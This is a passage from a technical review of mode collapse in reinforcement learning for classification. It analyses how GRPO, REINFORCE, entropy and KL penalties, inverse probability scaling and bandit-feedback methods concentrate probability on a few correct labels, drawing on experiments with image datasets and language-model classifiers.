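Suppose that the wrong label has disappeared and only "dog" and "ball" remain, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and a reward of 1 each. REINFORCE with a baseline of zero still updates the policy after every draw. Drawing "dog" raises its lead in logits by $2\eta(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and drawing "ball" lowers it by $2\eta p$. At $p=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$, the lead rises by 0.02 or falls by 0.18. Weighted by how often each label is drawn, these changes average to zero, so the lead follows a random walk. Its steps are smaller on average when one label dominates, so the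 policy tends to stay near uneven splits. With a baseline of 1, which equals the reward, the updates are zero and the split doesn't change.

GRPO needs no tuning to stop updating when every rollout in a group is correct, because the rewards are all equal. The balance between "dog" and "ball" can shift only in groups that contain both correct and wrong labels. In those groups, every correct rollout has the same advantage, so the label with more rollouts gains more. GRPO speeds this up by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When wrong labels are rare, the expected drift between two correct labels is about $\sqrt{G-1}$ times that of the exact gradient, where $G$ is the number of rollouts in a group. With eight rollouts, that is 2.6 times.

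Lochab and colleagues directly tested how GRPO behaves when several outputs earn equal rewards, using a softmax policy with 20 possible output tokens, three of which were correct. They trained the policy for 300 steps from each of three starting points, with five random seeds per starting point.

| Starting ratio of the correct tokens | Winner in five runs | Final entropy among correct tokens, share of maximum |
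|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial favourite, five times | About 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial favourite, five times | About 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | First token three times, the others once each | Collapse in every run |

If one other token held all the remaining probability, an entropy of 16% would mean that the favourite had about 96% of the total probability of correct answers, and 32% would mean about 89%. That total stayed high throughout, so accuracy would not have revealed the loss of diversity.

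In the runs that started even, exact gradients would have kept the three tokens equal, so sampling must have separated them. With the mild 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 start, the token with the highest starting probability won every time, which suggests that drift towards the leading token also played a part. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often a weaker label might overtake one with a small lead.

To explain the result, Lochab and colleagues derive an expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers:

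$$\eta\,A^+K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2),$$

where $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct rollout and $K$ is the group size. They conclude that the ratio diverges at an accelerating speed. This would be right if $A^+$ were constant, but it shrinks as wrong answers become rare and is zero when every rollout is correct. In the exact derivation above, the log-ratio eventually grows only like $\tfrac12\ln t$, so it slows down. Fast collapse needs large steps or many mixed groups while the policy still makes mistakes.

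### Does maximising expected reward make collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected reward inevitably concentrates a policy on few outcomes, whatever the exploration strategy or entropy regularisation. According to their abstract, the log-probability ratio of two outcomes changes linearly with the difference in their rewards. If that were the whole rule, two equally rewarded labels would keep their starting ratio throughout training.

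Their theorem has a different rule. With $a_i=r_i-\bar r$ for the advantage of outcome $i$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_ia_i-p_ja_j.$$

For equal rewards, the right-hand side becomes $a\,(p_i-p_j)$. Equally rewarded labels therefore collapse onto one only if their probabilities start unequal or noise makes them unequal. The policy must also keep sampling outcomes with a lower reward, because otherwise $a$ is zero and the split between the labels stops changing. The rule in the abstract does hold for exact natural policy gradient, which removes the factor $p_i$ from the update, so equally rewarded labels keep the ratio of their probabilities.

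An entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum can spread probability over several labels, so the claim that regularisation cannot prevent collapse is also too strong. But Sinha and colleagues show that an entropy bonus can fail in practice. In a small grid world with two equally rewarded endpoints, A and B, 35 paths led to A and 7 to B. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both endpoints early in training but ended with nearly 100% of its samples at A.

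If the entropy bonus covers whole paths rather than endpoints, the best policy gives every rewarded path the same probability. Since 35 of the 42 rewarded paths end at A, A gets 83% of the probability. The observed collapse was more severe, so the bonus was too weak to maintain even this uneven split. Similarly, if many more of a language model's lines of reasoning end in "dog" than in "ball", a bonus for varied text may still leave "dog" much more likely than "ball".

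### Giving rare correct answers more weight

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which they call inverse probability scaling. The algorithm treats the divisor as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The logits then follow

$$\dot z_i=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k.$$

If two labels earn the same reward, the probability of the more likely one now rises more slowly, so the gap closes. If no reward is negative and at least one is positive, the policy provably converges to $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$. With 0/1 rewards, this splits the probability evenly among the correct labels and gives none to the wrong ones.

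Partial credit is a problem for a classifier trained this way because it gives wrong labels some of the probability. Suppose there are ten labels, any well-formatted label earns 0.1, and the single correct one earns 1 more. The rewards add up to 2, so the correct label ends up with a probability of 1.1/2, or 55%. The designer would have to remove the format reward before scaling.

In GRPO, the method divides each correct rollout's reward by its label's frequency in the group, which serves as an estimate of the label's probability. If eight rollouts contain six "dog", one "ball" and one wrong "cat", the scaled rewards are 1.33, 8 and 0, with a mean of 2. After normalisation, the "ball" rollout has an advantage of +2.60, the "cat" rollout −0.87 and each "dog" rollout −0.29, although "dog" is correct. If the group has seven "dog" and one "ball", ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the scaled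 version still gives "ball" a positive advantage. If all eight are "dog", neither version makes an update, so scaling can't restore a label that the policy no longer samples.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer, and measured how many of the valid answers it eventually produced.

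| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains on a problem very close to labelling with several correct labels, but they depend on group size. On the causal task, the scaled method reached only 17.6% with four rollouts per group. Larger groups reached between 25.6% and 43.9%, without improving steadily as group size increased. One reason four rollouts did poorly is that any sampled answer makes up at least a quarter of the group, so the method treats a very rare answer as if it had a probability of 25%. Frequencies should be easier to estimate for a small label set than for free-form answers.

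Lochab and colleagues take a different route with Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). Let $Z$ be the total probability of correct answers, $q$ the policy's distribution among them, and $u$ the uniform distribution over the same answers. UCPO maximises

$$\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q).$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match. This objective has a single optimum, which splits probability evenly among the correct labels and gives none to wrong answers. The order of $u$ and $q$ in the divergence affects how strongly a rare label recovers. If two correct labels split probability 99 to 1, this penalty pushes the rare label's logit up with a strength of 0.49, compared with about 0.045 for a bonus on the entropy of $q$.

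The version used inside GRPO is weaker than the objective. It moves part of the advantage from common correct rollouts to rare ones while keeping the total the same. When every rollout is correct, the total is zero, so there is nothing to move. Even in a mixed group, the common label's lead can keep growing. In the same group of six "dog", one "ball" and one "cat", with policy probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, "ball" gets 23% of the positive advantage instead of 14% when $\tau=0.2$, the value used for language models. "Dog" still gets 77%, and its lead in logits grows about three quarters as much as under standard GRPO.

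This calculation is hard to reconcile with the 20-token test, in which UCPO kept probability spread almost evenly across the correct tokens. A larger $\tau$ or an update that follows the full objective could explain the difference.

In three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, training with UCPO instead of GRPO raised the average share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed in two of the models and fell by 2 points in the smallest. Such problems usually have one final answer, so the variety is in the solutions, and the results are indirect evidence about labels.

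### What entropy bonuses and KL penalties aim for

Adding $\tau H(\pi)$, a bonus on the policy's entropy in nats, to the expected reward makes the best policy unique:

$$\pi(a)\propto e^{r(a)/\tau}.$$

Equally rewarded labels get equal probability, wherever they started. Wrong labels keep some probability too, and how much depends on their number. With three correct labels, the optimal policy gives the wrong labels the following total:

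| Strength of the bonus, $\tau$ | 20 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.7% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 98% |

Lochab and colleagues state that a sufficiently small $\tau$ leaves no probability on wrong outputs, which contradicts this formula. Their proof assumes that removing a small probability $\varepsilon$ from the wrong outputs lowers entropy by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. The actual reduction includes a term $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which exceeds any such multiple when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The error matters little in practice for 20 outputs and $\tau=0.1$. In their 20-token experiment, a stronger bonus moved more probability to wrong tokens, which is the direction the formula predicts.

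A KL penalty instead keeps the policy near a reference policy, usually the model before reward training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the optimum for the usual form, a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$:

$$\pi(a)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Two equally rewarded labels have the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same at the optimum as in the reference. If "dog" and "ball" earn the same reward and the reference gives "dog" 45%, "ball" 5% and "cat" 50%, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ gives "dog" 90%, "ball" 10% and "cat" less than 0.01%. If sampling noise pushes the ratio of "dog" to "ball" from 9:1 to 99:1, the penalty pulls it back towards 9:1 rather than to an even split.

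*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every label with a nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak because any softmax policy with finite logits already meets it, and a label that starts with a probability of one in a million can stay about that rare.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice between this "reverse" KL and the "forward" version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, determines the family of target distributions, contrary to the common belief that the forward version covers more modes. They find that both versions tend to specify concentrated targets when regularisation is weak or verifiable rewards are equal.

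For tied labels, a short calculation shows why changing the direction doesn't help. The optimum under the forward penalty is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\lambda-r(a)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards give equal denominators, so a 9:1 ratio again stays at 9:1. Weak regularisation has a separate effect on labels that nearly tie. Under the reverse penalty, a reward gap of 0.1 at $\beta=0.02$ multiplies their ratio by $e^5$, or about 148.

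GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the designer should choose the target distribution directly. Their method, MARA, defines a target with several modes. For labels with known rewards, one simple way to get an even split under the reverse penalty is to add $\beta\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$ to the reward of each correct label. This bonus cancels the reference probability in the optimum. In the example above, with $\beta=0.1$, the bonus would be 0.08 for "dog" and 0.30 for "ball".

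### A proposal to limit the total update

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a post by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn on the forum LessWrong, proposes changing how the advantage is calculated. Their method, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), replaces the usual baseline with an estimate of the reward for the action taken. Once that estimate is correct, the advantage is zero and further draws of that action have no effect.

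In the paper's example, a language model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The model starts with equal probabilities for the two words and reward estimates of zero. The first time it samples "wedding", that word's logit rises by 1, and the first time it samples "party", that word's logit rises by 0.5. Learning then stops, with a probability of about 62% for "wedding" and 38% for "party". Ordinary policy gradient would keep raising the probability of "wedding" indefinitely.

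In this simple setting, ACTDE's final policy is proportional to the starting policy times $e^{r(a)}$. This is the reverse-KL optimum with $\beta=1$, so ACTDE also keeps the starting ratio of probabilities between equally rewarded labels.

Turner and Einhorn blame the ordinary method's behaviour on a baseline that swings as the policy tries different actions. One respondent attributes the swings to the learning rate of the baseline estimate, and mode collapse to poor exploration. Turner answers that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate. The respondent is right that logits can grow without swings, because exact policy gradient has an exact baseline and still raises the better action's logit without limit. When there are only two labels and they earn the same reward, an accurate baseline already makes every update zero.

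Another reply points out that entropy and KL regularisation have optima that are easier to analyse. It adds that earlier researchers used action-dependent baselines to reduce variance, with a correction that left the optimal policy unchanged. ACTDE omits this correction by design.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Einhorn trained a small transformer to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where the best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned this immediately. ACTDE alternated at first but then drifted away from the best strategy towards a mixed one, possibly uniformly random, without settling on a single action. Its results were inconsistent across trials.

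A commenter objects that some choices should collapse completely, such as a warehouse robot's choice between shelving a box and injuring a co-worker. The same objection applies to a classifier's wrong labels. If four labels start out equally likely and only the correct one earns a reward of 1, ACTDE's final policy gives the correct label a probability of only 47.5%. Multiplying the reward by ten raises this to 99.99%, so the designer still has to choose a reward scale, much as they would choose the strength of a KL penalty.

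## Experiments on classification datasets turned into bandit problems

Most of the mechanisms described so far come from theory or from toy bandits with a few inputs. Converted image datasets are a harder test because thousands of inputs share one network. Most studies of this kind report only error rates, but we can still use these to work out the maximum number of labels a policy could have stopped using. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a policy gets at least 10% of the images wrong for each label it never uses.

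### Maximising expected reward when every reward is known

Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, asked whether expected reward is a good training objective even when the learner knows the reward of every label. They first proved that it can have many local optima. Their proof starts with a single input and five actions that earn 1, 2, −1, 2 and 1. One parameter $w$ sets the logits to $2w$, $w$, 0, $-w$ and $-2w$, which gives an expected reward of

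$$v(w)=\frac{2\cosh 2w+4\cosh w-1}{2\cosh 2w+2\cosh w+1}.$$

This is 1 at $w=0$, rises to about 1.11 at $w\approx\pm1.38$, and falls back towards 1 as $|w|$ grows further, so it has two peaks. Joining $t$ copies of the example, each with its own parameter, gives $5t$ actions and $2^t$ local maxima, so a problem with 50 actions has 1,024 local maxima.

The printed proof has a small gap. Each parameter has two peaks only if the expected reward is below 1.2, not whenever it is between 1 and 2, as stated. The result still holds because the reward in this example never exceeds 1.11.

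It is less clear that the theorem explains bad results in practice. All the maxima in the construction are equally good, and Chen and colleagues only suggest that a small change would make one of them better than the rest. No value of $w$ makes either of the actions worth 2 the most probable. Like the four-action example of Lin and colleagues, the construction is a worst case for logits that share parameters.

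Chen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST's handwritten digits for 100 epochs, and chose the learning rate and other settings on validation data. When they maximised expected reward directly, 6 of 20 runs got stuck on a poor plateau. Training did not sample labels, so unlucky draws can't explain these failures.

A ResNet-20 trained for 250 epochs on the CIFAR-10 photographs had a test error of 19.9% when it maximised expected reward, compared with 10.4% for log-likelihood (ordinary cross-entropy training) and 10.7% for an alternative objective called the reversed KL. Expected reward also gave the highest training error, which suggests slow optimisation rather than overfitting. With 2,000 epochs of training, every objective except squared error reached a test error of about 6.5%.

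The long run is the best evidence here on whether the damage is permanent. The damage was not permanent in this case, although recovery took up to eight times as much training. Razin and colleagues saw a more persistent stall in their image experiments, but they had deliberately trained the network on wrong labels first.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how often each label was predicted. CIFAR-10's test set is balanced, so a policy with an error of 19.9% can be leaving out at most one label, and one with an error of 6.5% can't be leaving out any. The slow run may have neglected one class or made mistakes across all ten. The stuck MNIST runs could have lost several digits, but the average error rates are not enough to tell.

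### A surrogate for expected reward

To replace expected reward, Chen and colleagues start by adding an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$. The optimal policy is then $p(a)\propto e^{r(a)/\tau}$, as with any entropy bonus, and a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

This is still hard to minimise, because as a function of the logits it is not convex: it can have flat stretches and more than one valley. Swapping the two distributions makes it convex. The full surrogate loss is

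$$L=\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)+\frac{\tau}{4}\left\|z-\frac{r-v}{\tau}\right\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of logits, $r$ the list of rewards and $v$ any constant. The first term is the reversed KL. The second pulls each logit towards a fixed target and ensures that $L$ is never smaller than the shortfall above. If training brings $L$ to within 0.01 of its minimum, which is zero, the policy is therefore within 0.01 of the best value of the entropy-regularised objective. Chen and colleagues call this property calibration.

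With 0/1 rewards, minimising the reversed KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, is the same as cross-entropy training with label smoothing, a standard technique that slightly softens the labels. For example, with ten labels and $\tau=0.2$, the target $p$ gives the correct label a probability of 94.3% and each wrong label about 0.6%. As one would expect, the reversed KL's error on CIFAR-10 was very close to that of log-likelihood.

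The swap also removes the factor that slows learning for rare labels. The reversed KL moves each logit by $p(a)-\pi(a)$, before scaling by $\tau$. The policy in the earlier example gives the correct label D a probability of 0.01 and the wrong label A 0.90. With $\tau=0.2$, D's logit rises at a rate of 0.97, compared with 0.0099 under the reward gradient.

The guarantee has two limits. First, the loss is convex in the logits but not in the weights of a deep network, so training can still get stuck. Second, the composite objective that Chen and colleagues recommend in practice is a tuned mixture. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with only one observed reward per image, the best mixture put a weight of 0.95 on expected reward and only 0.05 on the average of the two surrogate terms.

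### One observed label per image

In those experiments, a separate logging policy had already chosen a label for each image. The log recorded the label $a_i$, its reward $r_i$ and the probability $\beta(a_i\mid x_i)$ with which the logging policy had chosen it. The standard estimate of what another policy would earn is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

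Logged data does not solve the problem of labels that a policy no longer tries. The log still supplies rewards for these labels, but each reward is weighted by the policy's probability of the label divided by the logging policy's. If the logging policy picks among ten labels at random, the correct label appears in one entry out of ten. If $\pi$ gives that label a probability of 0.01, on-policy sampling would draw it only once in a hundred times. But the logged entry has a weight of $0.01/0.1=0.1$, which exactly cancels the tenfold advantage, so the average update is the ordinary reward gradient and is just as slow.

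To apply the surrogate to logged data, Chen and colleagues fill in the missing rewards with the model's own logits, multiplied by $\tau$. In the simplest version, the observed label's logit moves towards $r/\tau$, so a correct label's logit does not keep growing. This version worked better than the unbiased one for the reversed KL.

With a random logging policy, the composite beat direct maximisation on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 epochs of training closed most of the gap. Chen and colleagues also used logs from *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018). After long training on these logs, the test errors were as follows.

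| Logged entries | Composite | Expected reward | Reversed KL | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8.34% | 8.71% | 16.00% | 21.85% |
| 100,000 | 6.92% | 7.51% | 9.85% | 18.26% |
| 150,000 | 6.57% | 6.92% | 8.68% | 14.65% |
| 250,000 | 6.36% | 6.66% | 8.75% | 12.86% |

Direct maximisation stays within 0.6 points of the composite throughout and beats the reversed KL used alone. This is probably partly because the logging policy was right about half the time, whereas a random one is right for one image in ten. The direct policy's error was below 10% even with the smallest log, which means that no label had disappeared from its outputs.

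### Networks that memorise the log

A flexible network trained on logged data can also raise its estimated reward by copying the logging policy's choices, whether or not they were correct. Swaminathan and Joachims named this problem propensity overfitting in 2015.

The following original calculation shows how. Suppose ten labels are equally common, the logging policy chooses at random, and training subtracts a constant baseline from every reward. One network has memorised the log and repeats the logged label for each training image, so it is right 10% of the time. Another always gives the correct label.

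| Baseline | Estimated reward for copying the log | Estimated reward for always being correct |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

With a baseline of −0.1, even a wrong label has an adjusted reward of 0.1, so training rewards the network for copying it. The network's estimated reward of 2.0 is impossible, since no adjusted reward exceeds 1.1. With a baseline of 0, nine in ten entries have no effect on training, and the two networks tie. With a baseline of 0.1, each wrong entry counts as evidence against its label.

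The self-normalised estimate corrects for copying by dividing $\hat V$ by the average weight $\pi/\beta$, which should be close to 1. The copying network has an average weight of 10, so its score with a baseline of −0.1 falls from 2.0 to 0.2, its true average on the training images. The correct network has an average weight of 1, so its score stays at 1.1.

This ratio does not suit training on small batches, so Joachims and colleagues trained a network with each of several fixed baselines and kept the network with the best self-normalised estimate. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20. With enough logged entries (they used up to 250,000), the network matched the test error of the same architecture trained by cross-entropy on all 50,000 labelled images. They also tried setting the baseline to the policy's estimated expected loss, a common choice for REINFORCE, and found it far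 from optimal. They report error rates but no label counts.

*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem more generally. It calls an objective action-stable if one prediction is optimal for an input no matter which label is in the log. Policy-based objectives have this property only when exactly one label has a positive adjusted reward. For 0/1 labels, any baseline between 0 and 1 achieves this. Value-based learning, which predicts each label's reward and then picks the label with the highest prediction, is always action-stable, because the true rewards are the best prediction whichever label is in the log.

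They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with baselines of −0.1 and 0.1. With the −0.1 baseline, the policy-based method had by far the most error due to partial feedback. With a random logging policy, value-based learning did best. With the logging policy of Joachims and colleagues, the 0.1 baseline did about as well as value-based learning. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiments measured lost reward, not label use.

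These results are hard to reconcile with the squared-error column in the earlier table of test errors. Minimising squared error on observed rewards is a form of value-based learning, and Chen and colleagues found it far worse than direct maximisation on logs from the same logging policy. The two groups used different networks and schedules, and Chen and colleagues scaled the squared-error loss down by a factor of 100 to stabilise training, which may have slowed it considerably. Whether policy-based or value-based learning works better seems to depend a good deal on the details of training.

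A network that copies a log of random choices has not collapsed, because it uses all ten labels about equally often. Complete collapse is possible in the opposite case, where every adjusted reward is negative. The highest possible estimate is then zero, which a policy reaches by never giving an image its logged label. If one label never appears in the log, the policy can do this by giving that label to every image. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result.

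### Counting labels during training

*Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) provides the most direct evidence about label use. It tracks batch-entropy, its term for the marginal entropy of the labels across a fixed evaluation set, and plots how often the policy chose each label.

Their simplest experiment trained two linear classifiers on MNIST with 0/1 rewards, one image at a time. One used policy gradient without a baseline, and the other used Q-learning, a value-based method. Both learned the task in a similar time, but the policy-gradient classifier did not predict the digits 2, 7 and 8 for most of training. Its marginal entropy dropped early and recovered only near the end. The Q-learning classifier had no similar drop.

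This label collapse was temporary and happened on a real dataset with roughly balanced classes. Those three digits make up about 30% of MNIST, so accuracy could not have exceeded about 70% while they were missing. A learning curve would show the low accuracy but not its cause.

Dereventsov and colleagues trace the effect to the update rule. Suppose the policy samples label $a$ on image $s$ and gets it right. With step size $\eta$, the logit of label $k$ on any other image $x$ changes by

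$$\eta\,\bigl(\mathbb 1[a=k]-\pi(k\mid s)\bigr)\,\langle s,x\rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle s,x\rangle$ is large when the two images have bright pixels in the same places, and it is never negative because pixel values run from 0 to 1. Suppose the policy gives an image of a "1" probabilities of 0.3 for "1" and 0.1 for "7", and then labels it correctly. On every overlapping image, including images of sevens, the logit for "1" rises in proportion to 0.7 and the logit for "7" falls in proportion to 0.1. If the policy then labels a seven as "1", the reward is zero, and without a baseline the policy is not updated. Q-learning changes only the chosen label's output and lowers it after a mistake if it was above zero.

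Overlapping pixels can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy training of the same linear classifier has the same inner product and also lowers the other labels' logits. Under cross-entropy, every picture of a seven raises the logit for "7", whereas under policy gradient this happens only when the policy guesses "7". The toy result therefore fits the earlier account of ray interference.

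Dereventsov and colleagues then compared two policy-optimising methods, A2C and PPO, with DQN, a Q-learning method for neural networks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and three simulated recommendation tasks with 50 to 100 actions. On the image datasets, a correct label earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one $-1/9$, so random guessing earned zero on average. A2C and PPO also subtract a learned baseline, so wrong guesses could now lower a label's logit. The policy-optimising methods still tended to have lower marginal entropy than DQN during training, but this does not establish that their policies ended in a collapsed state.

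The comparison is not perfectly controlled. On MNIST, A2C and PPO used a learning rate of 0.001, while DQN used 0.0003. DQN also normally takes some random actions while it learns, which would keep rare labels in use. Practitioners often add an entropy bonus, but none of these policies had one, and Dereventsov and colleagues list its absence as a limitation. In the music task, several tracks can earn the same reward for one listener, so a policy may choose from a narrow set of tracks without losing reward.

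### Choosing modules instead of labels

A classifier can also use reward to train its internal choices. *Routing Networks* (Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer, 2017) builds image classifiers from a set of interchangeable modules, and a router picks the modules for each input in sequence. The router receives a reward of +1 if the final label is correct and −1 if not, while ordinary supervised gradients train the modules it selected.

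In this arrangement, a module improves only when the router selects it. This creates a feedback loop that labels lack, because whether a label is correct doesn't depend on how often the policy uses it. A module that is selected often early on gets more training, performs better and so earns more reward, while a module that is rarely selected stays bad. The router could settle on a few modules even if others would have been as good with equal training.

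Rosenbaum and colleagues found REINFORCE less suited to this changing environment and used the weighted policy learner instead, with a separate router for each task. As they describe it, the weighted policy learner multiplies a positive update by the module's current probability. A rarely used module would then gain probability slowly even when it performs well, as a rare label does under policy gradient.

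They also tested a bonus for choosing modules that the router had often used before, to try to make the network smaller. Accuracy was generally best with no bonus or a small one, and the exact setting made little difference. This is weak evidence about collapse, because the bonus was meant to encourage narrow choices, and even weaker evidence about label diversity, because the modules learned the labels from supervised gradients.

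### A greedy learner on hundreds of datasets

The main evidence against a general tendency to collapse comes from the 2018 bake-off by Bietti and colleagues. Of its 533 datasets, 525 had a single correct label per example, and the learners saw one reward per example. One completely greedy learner predicted the loss of each label with a linear model and always chose the label with the lowest prediction, breaking ties at random. Such a learner should be especially likely to abandon a correct label after a few early failures.

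It came a close second overall. The table gives the number of the 330 held-out datasets on which it did significantly better than each rival, minus the number on which it did significantly worse. The two columns differ only in the losses assigned to correct and wrong labels, which are −1 and 0 in one column and 0 and 1 in the other.

| Rival method | Loss coded −1/0 | Loss coded 0/1 |
|---|---|---|
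| RegCB, which favours labels with uncertain estimates | −7 | −64 |
| Cover-NU, which trains several deliberately different policies | +10 | −17 |
| Bagging, which trains several policies on resampled data | +50 | +36 |
| ε-greedy, which sometimes picks a random label | +54 | +52 |

The coding makes a large difference, although it does not change which label is best. The greedy learner also fell behind when Bietti and colleagues tuned every method separately for each dataset. With the −1/0 coding, it lost to RegCB by 30 datasets, to Cover-NU by 93 and to bagging by 22, but still beat ε-greedy by 58. They suggest that it fell behind because it had fewer settings to tune.

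The scoring also favors a greedy learner. It averages the loss of every label chosen during learning, so each wrong exploratory guess worsens the method's score. Ranking the methods only by their final classifiers might give a different order.

Bietti and colleagues attribute the greedy learner's success to the variety of the inputs. Each label has its own set of weights, so the label with the lowest predicted loss can change from one input to the next. In a collection of news stories, the word "wheat" might favour "grain" in one story, and "tariff" might favour "trade" in another. The learner therefore keeps trying both labels without an explicit exploration step and can correct its estimates for each. Under suitable assumptions about the variety of inputs, every label keeps a nonzero chance of being chosen at each step. Noise from the updates and random tie-breaking may also lead the learner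 to try different labels.

The earlier example of a greedy learner that never retried label D lacked this variety because it treated all the comments as one kind of input. The bake-off suggests that many real datasets do have it. In the bake-off, the greedy learner was strongest on easy datasets, where a supervised classifier makes few errors. It could struggle to find a good policy when it had few examples, and Cover-NU clearly beat it on some datasets.

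However, the bake-off does not test policy gradient. Its greedy learner updates only the score of the label it chose, as Q-learning does, so a correct guess doesn't lower the other labels' scores. The bake-off also measured average loss rather than label use, and a policy that always chooses the same label can have a low loss when class sizes are unequal. Varied inputs are least likely to help a rare class whose examples resemble those of a common class, because the rare label then never gets the highest score.

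## Experiments with language models trained to label

Language models can favour some labels even before reinforcement learning, so a fair test compares label counts from before and after training. Few studies publish both counts, but several publish enough per-class scores to estimate how the counts changed.

### Contracts, paper reviews and hospital readmissions

The clearest measurement of label use comes from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to write out its reasoning and then name a label. The three tasks had long inputs, averaging 2,200 to 3,200 tokens.

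| Task | Labels | Share of the rarest class | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a statement with a non-disclosure agreement (ContractNLI) | Entailment, contradiction, not mentioned | 11% | 7,191 |
| Predict a conference's decision from a paper's reviews (ICLR Review) | Accept, reject | 37% | 8,552 |
| Predict a patient's return to hospital from the discharge summary (MIMIC Readmission) | Readmitted, not readmitted | 22% | 8,000 |

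Reinforcement learning was the last of three stages. In the first, larger models wrote a rulebook for each task. In the second, GPT-4.1 mini used the rulebook to write reasoning for the training examples, making up to four attempts at each. Zhou and colleagues kept the first attempt that ended in the correct label and trained Qwen3-4B to imitate it. They repeated examples from the rarer classes until all classes were equally common, so the model trained on balanced classes just before reinforcement learning.

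The last stage used GRPO with eight rollouts per input and a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The full method, BD-GRPO, gives each class an equal share of every batch and drops groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward, since these produce no gradient. In a comparison run, the experimenters kept this filter but drew examples without regard to class. The macro-F1 scores were as follows.

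| Task | Before reinforcement learning | After, without class balancing | After, with class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.817 | 0.857 | 0.851 |
| Paper reviews | 0.821 | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| Readmission | 0.620 | 0.586 | 0.652 |

On the readmission task, the model trained without balancing predicted "readmitted" for only 6% of the 1,000 test patients, although 22% were readmitted. Even if every such prediction had been right, the model would have missed nearly three quarters of the readmitted patients. On the other two tasks, removing the balancing made almost no difference.

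### Did the collapse cost any reward?

To find out whether the nearly collapsed policy was giving up any reward, we need its accuracy, which follows from the published scores. If $t$ of the 60 "readmitted" predictions were right, the F1 scores of the two classes are

$$F_1(\text{readmitted})=\frac{2t}{60+220},\qquad F_1(\text{not readmitted})=\frac{2\,(720+t)}{940+780}.$$

Their average is 0.586 when $t$ is about 40. The model therefore correctly labelled about 40 of the returning patients and 760 of the others, an accuracy of about 80%. For the other models, Zhou and colleagues report both macro-F1 and balanced accuracy, which together determine the label counts. The figures below are approximate and were calculated for this report, except for the trained models' macro-F1 scores and the 6%.

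| Model | Patients labelled "readmitted" | Readmissions found | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not readmitted" | 0% | 0% | 78% | 0.44 |
| Supervised classifier without reasoning | 15% | 34% | 78% | 0.630 |
| Reasoning model before reinforcement learning | 23% | 43% | 73% | 0.620 |
| After, with class balancing | 18% | 40% | 78% | 0.652 |
| After, without class balancing | 6% | 18% | 80% | 0.586 |

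Before reinforcement learning, the model predicted readmission about as often as it happened, so reinforcement learning caused the drop to 6%.

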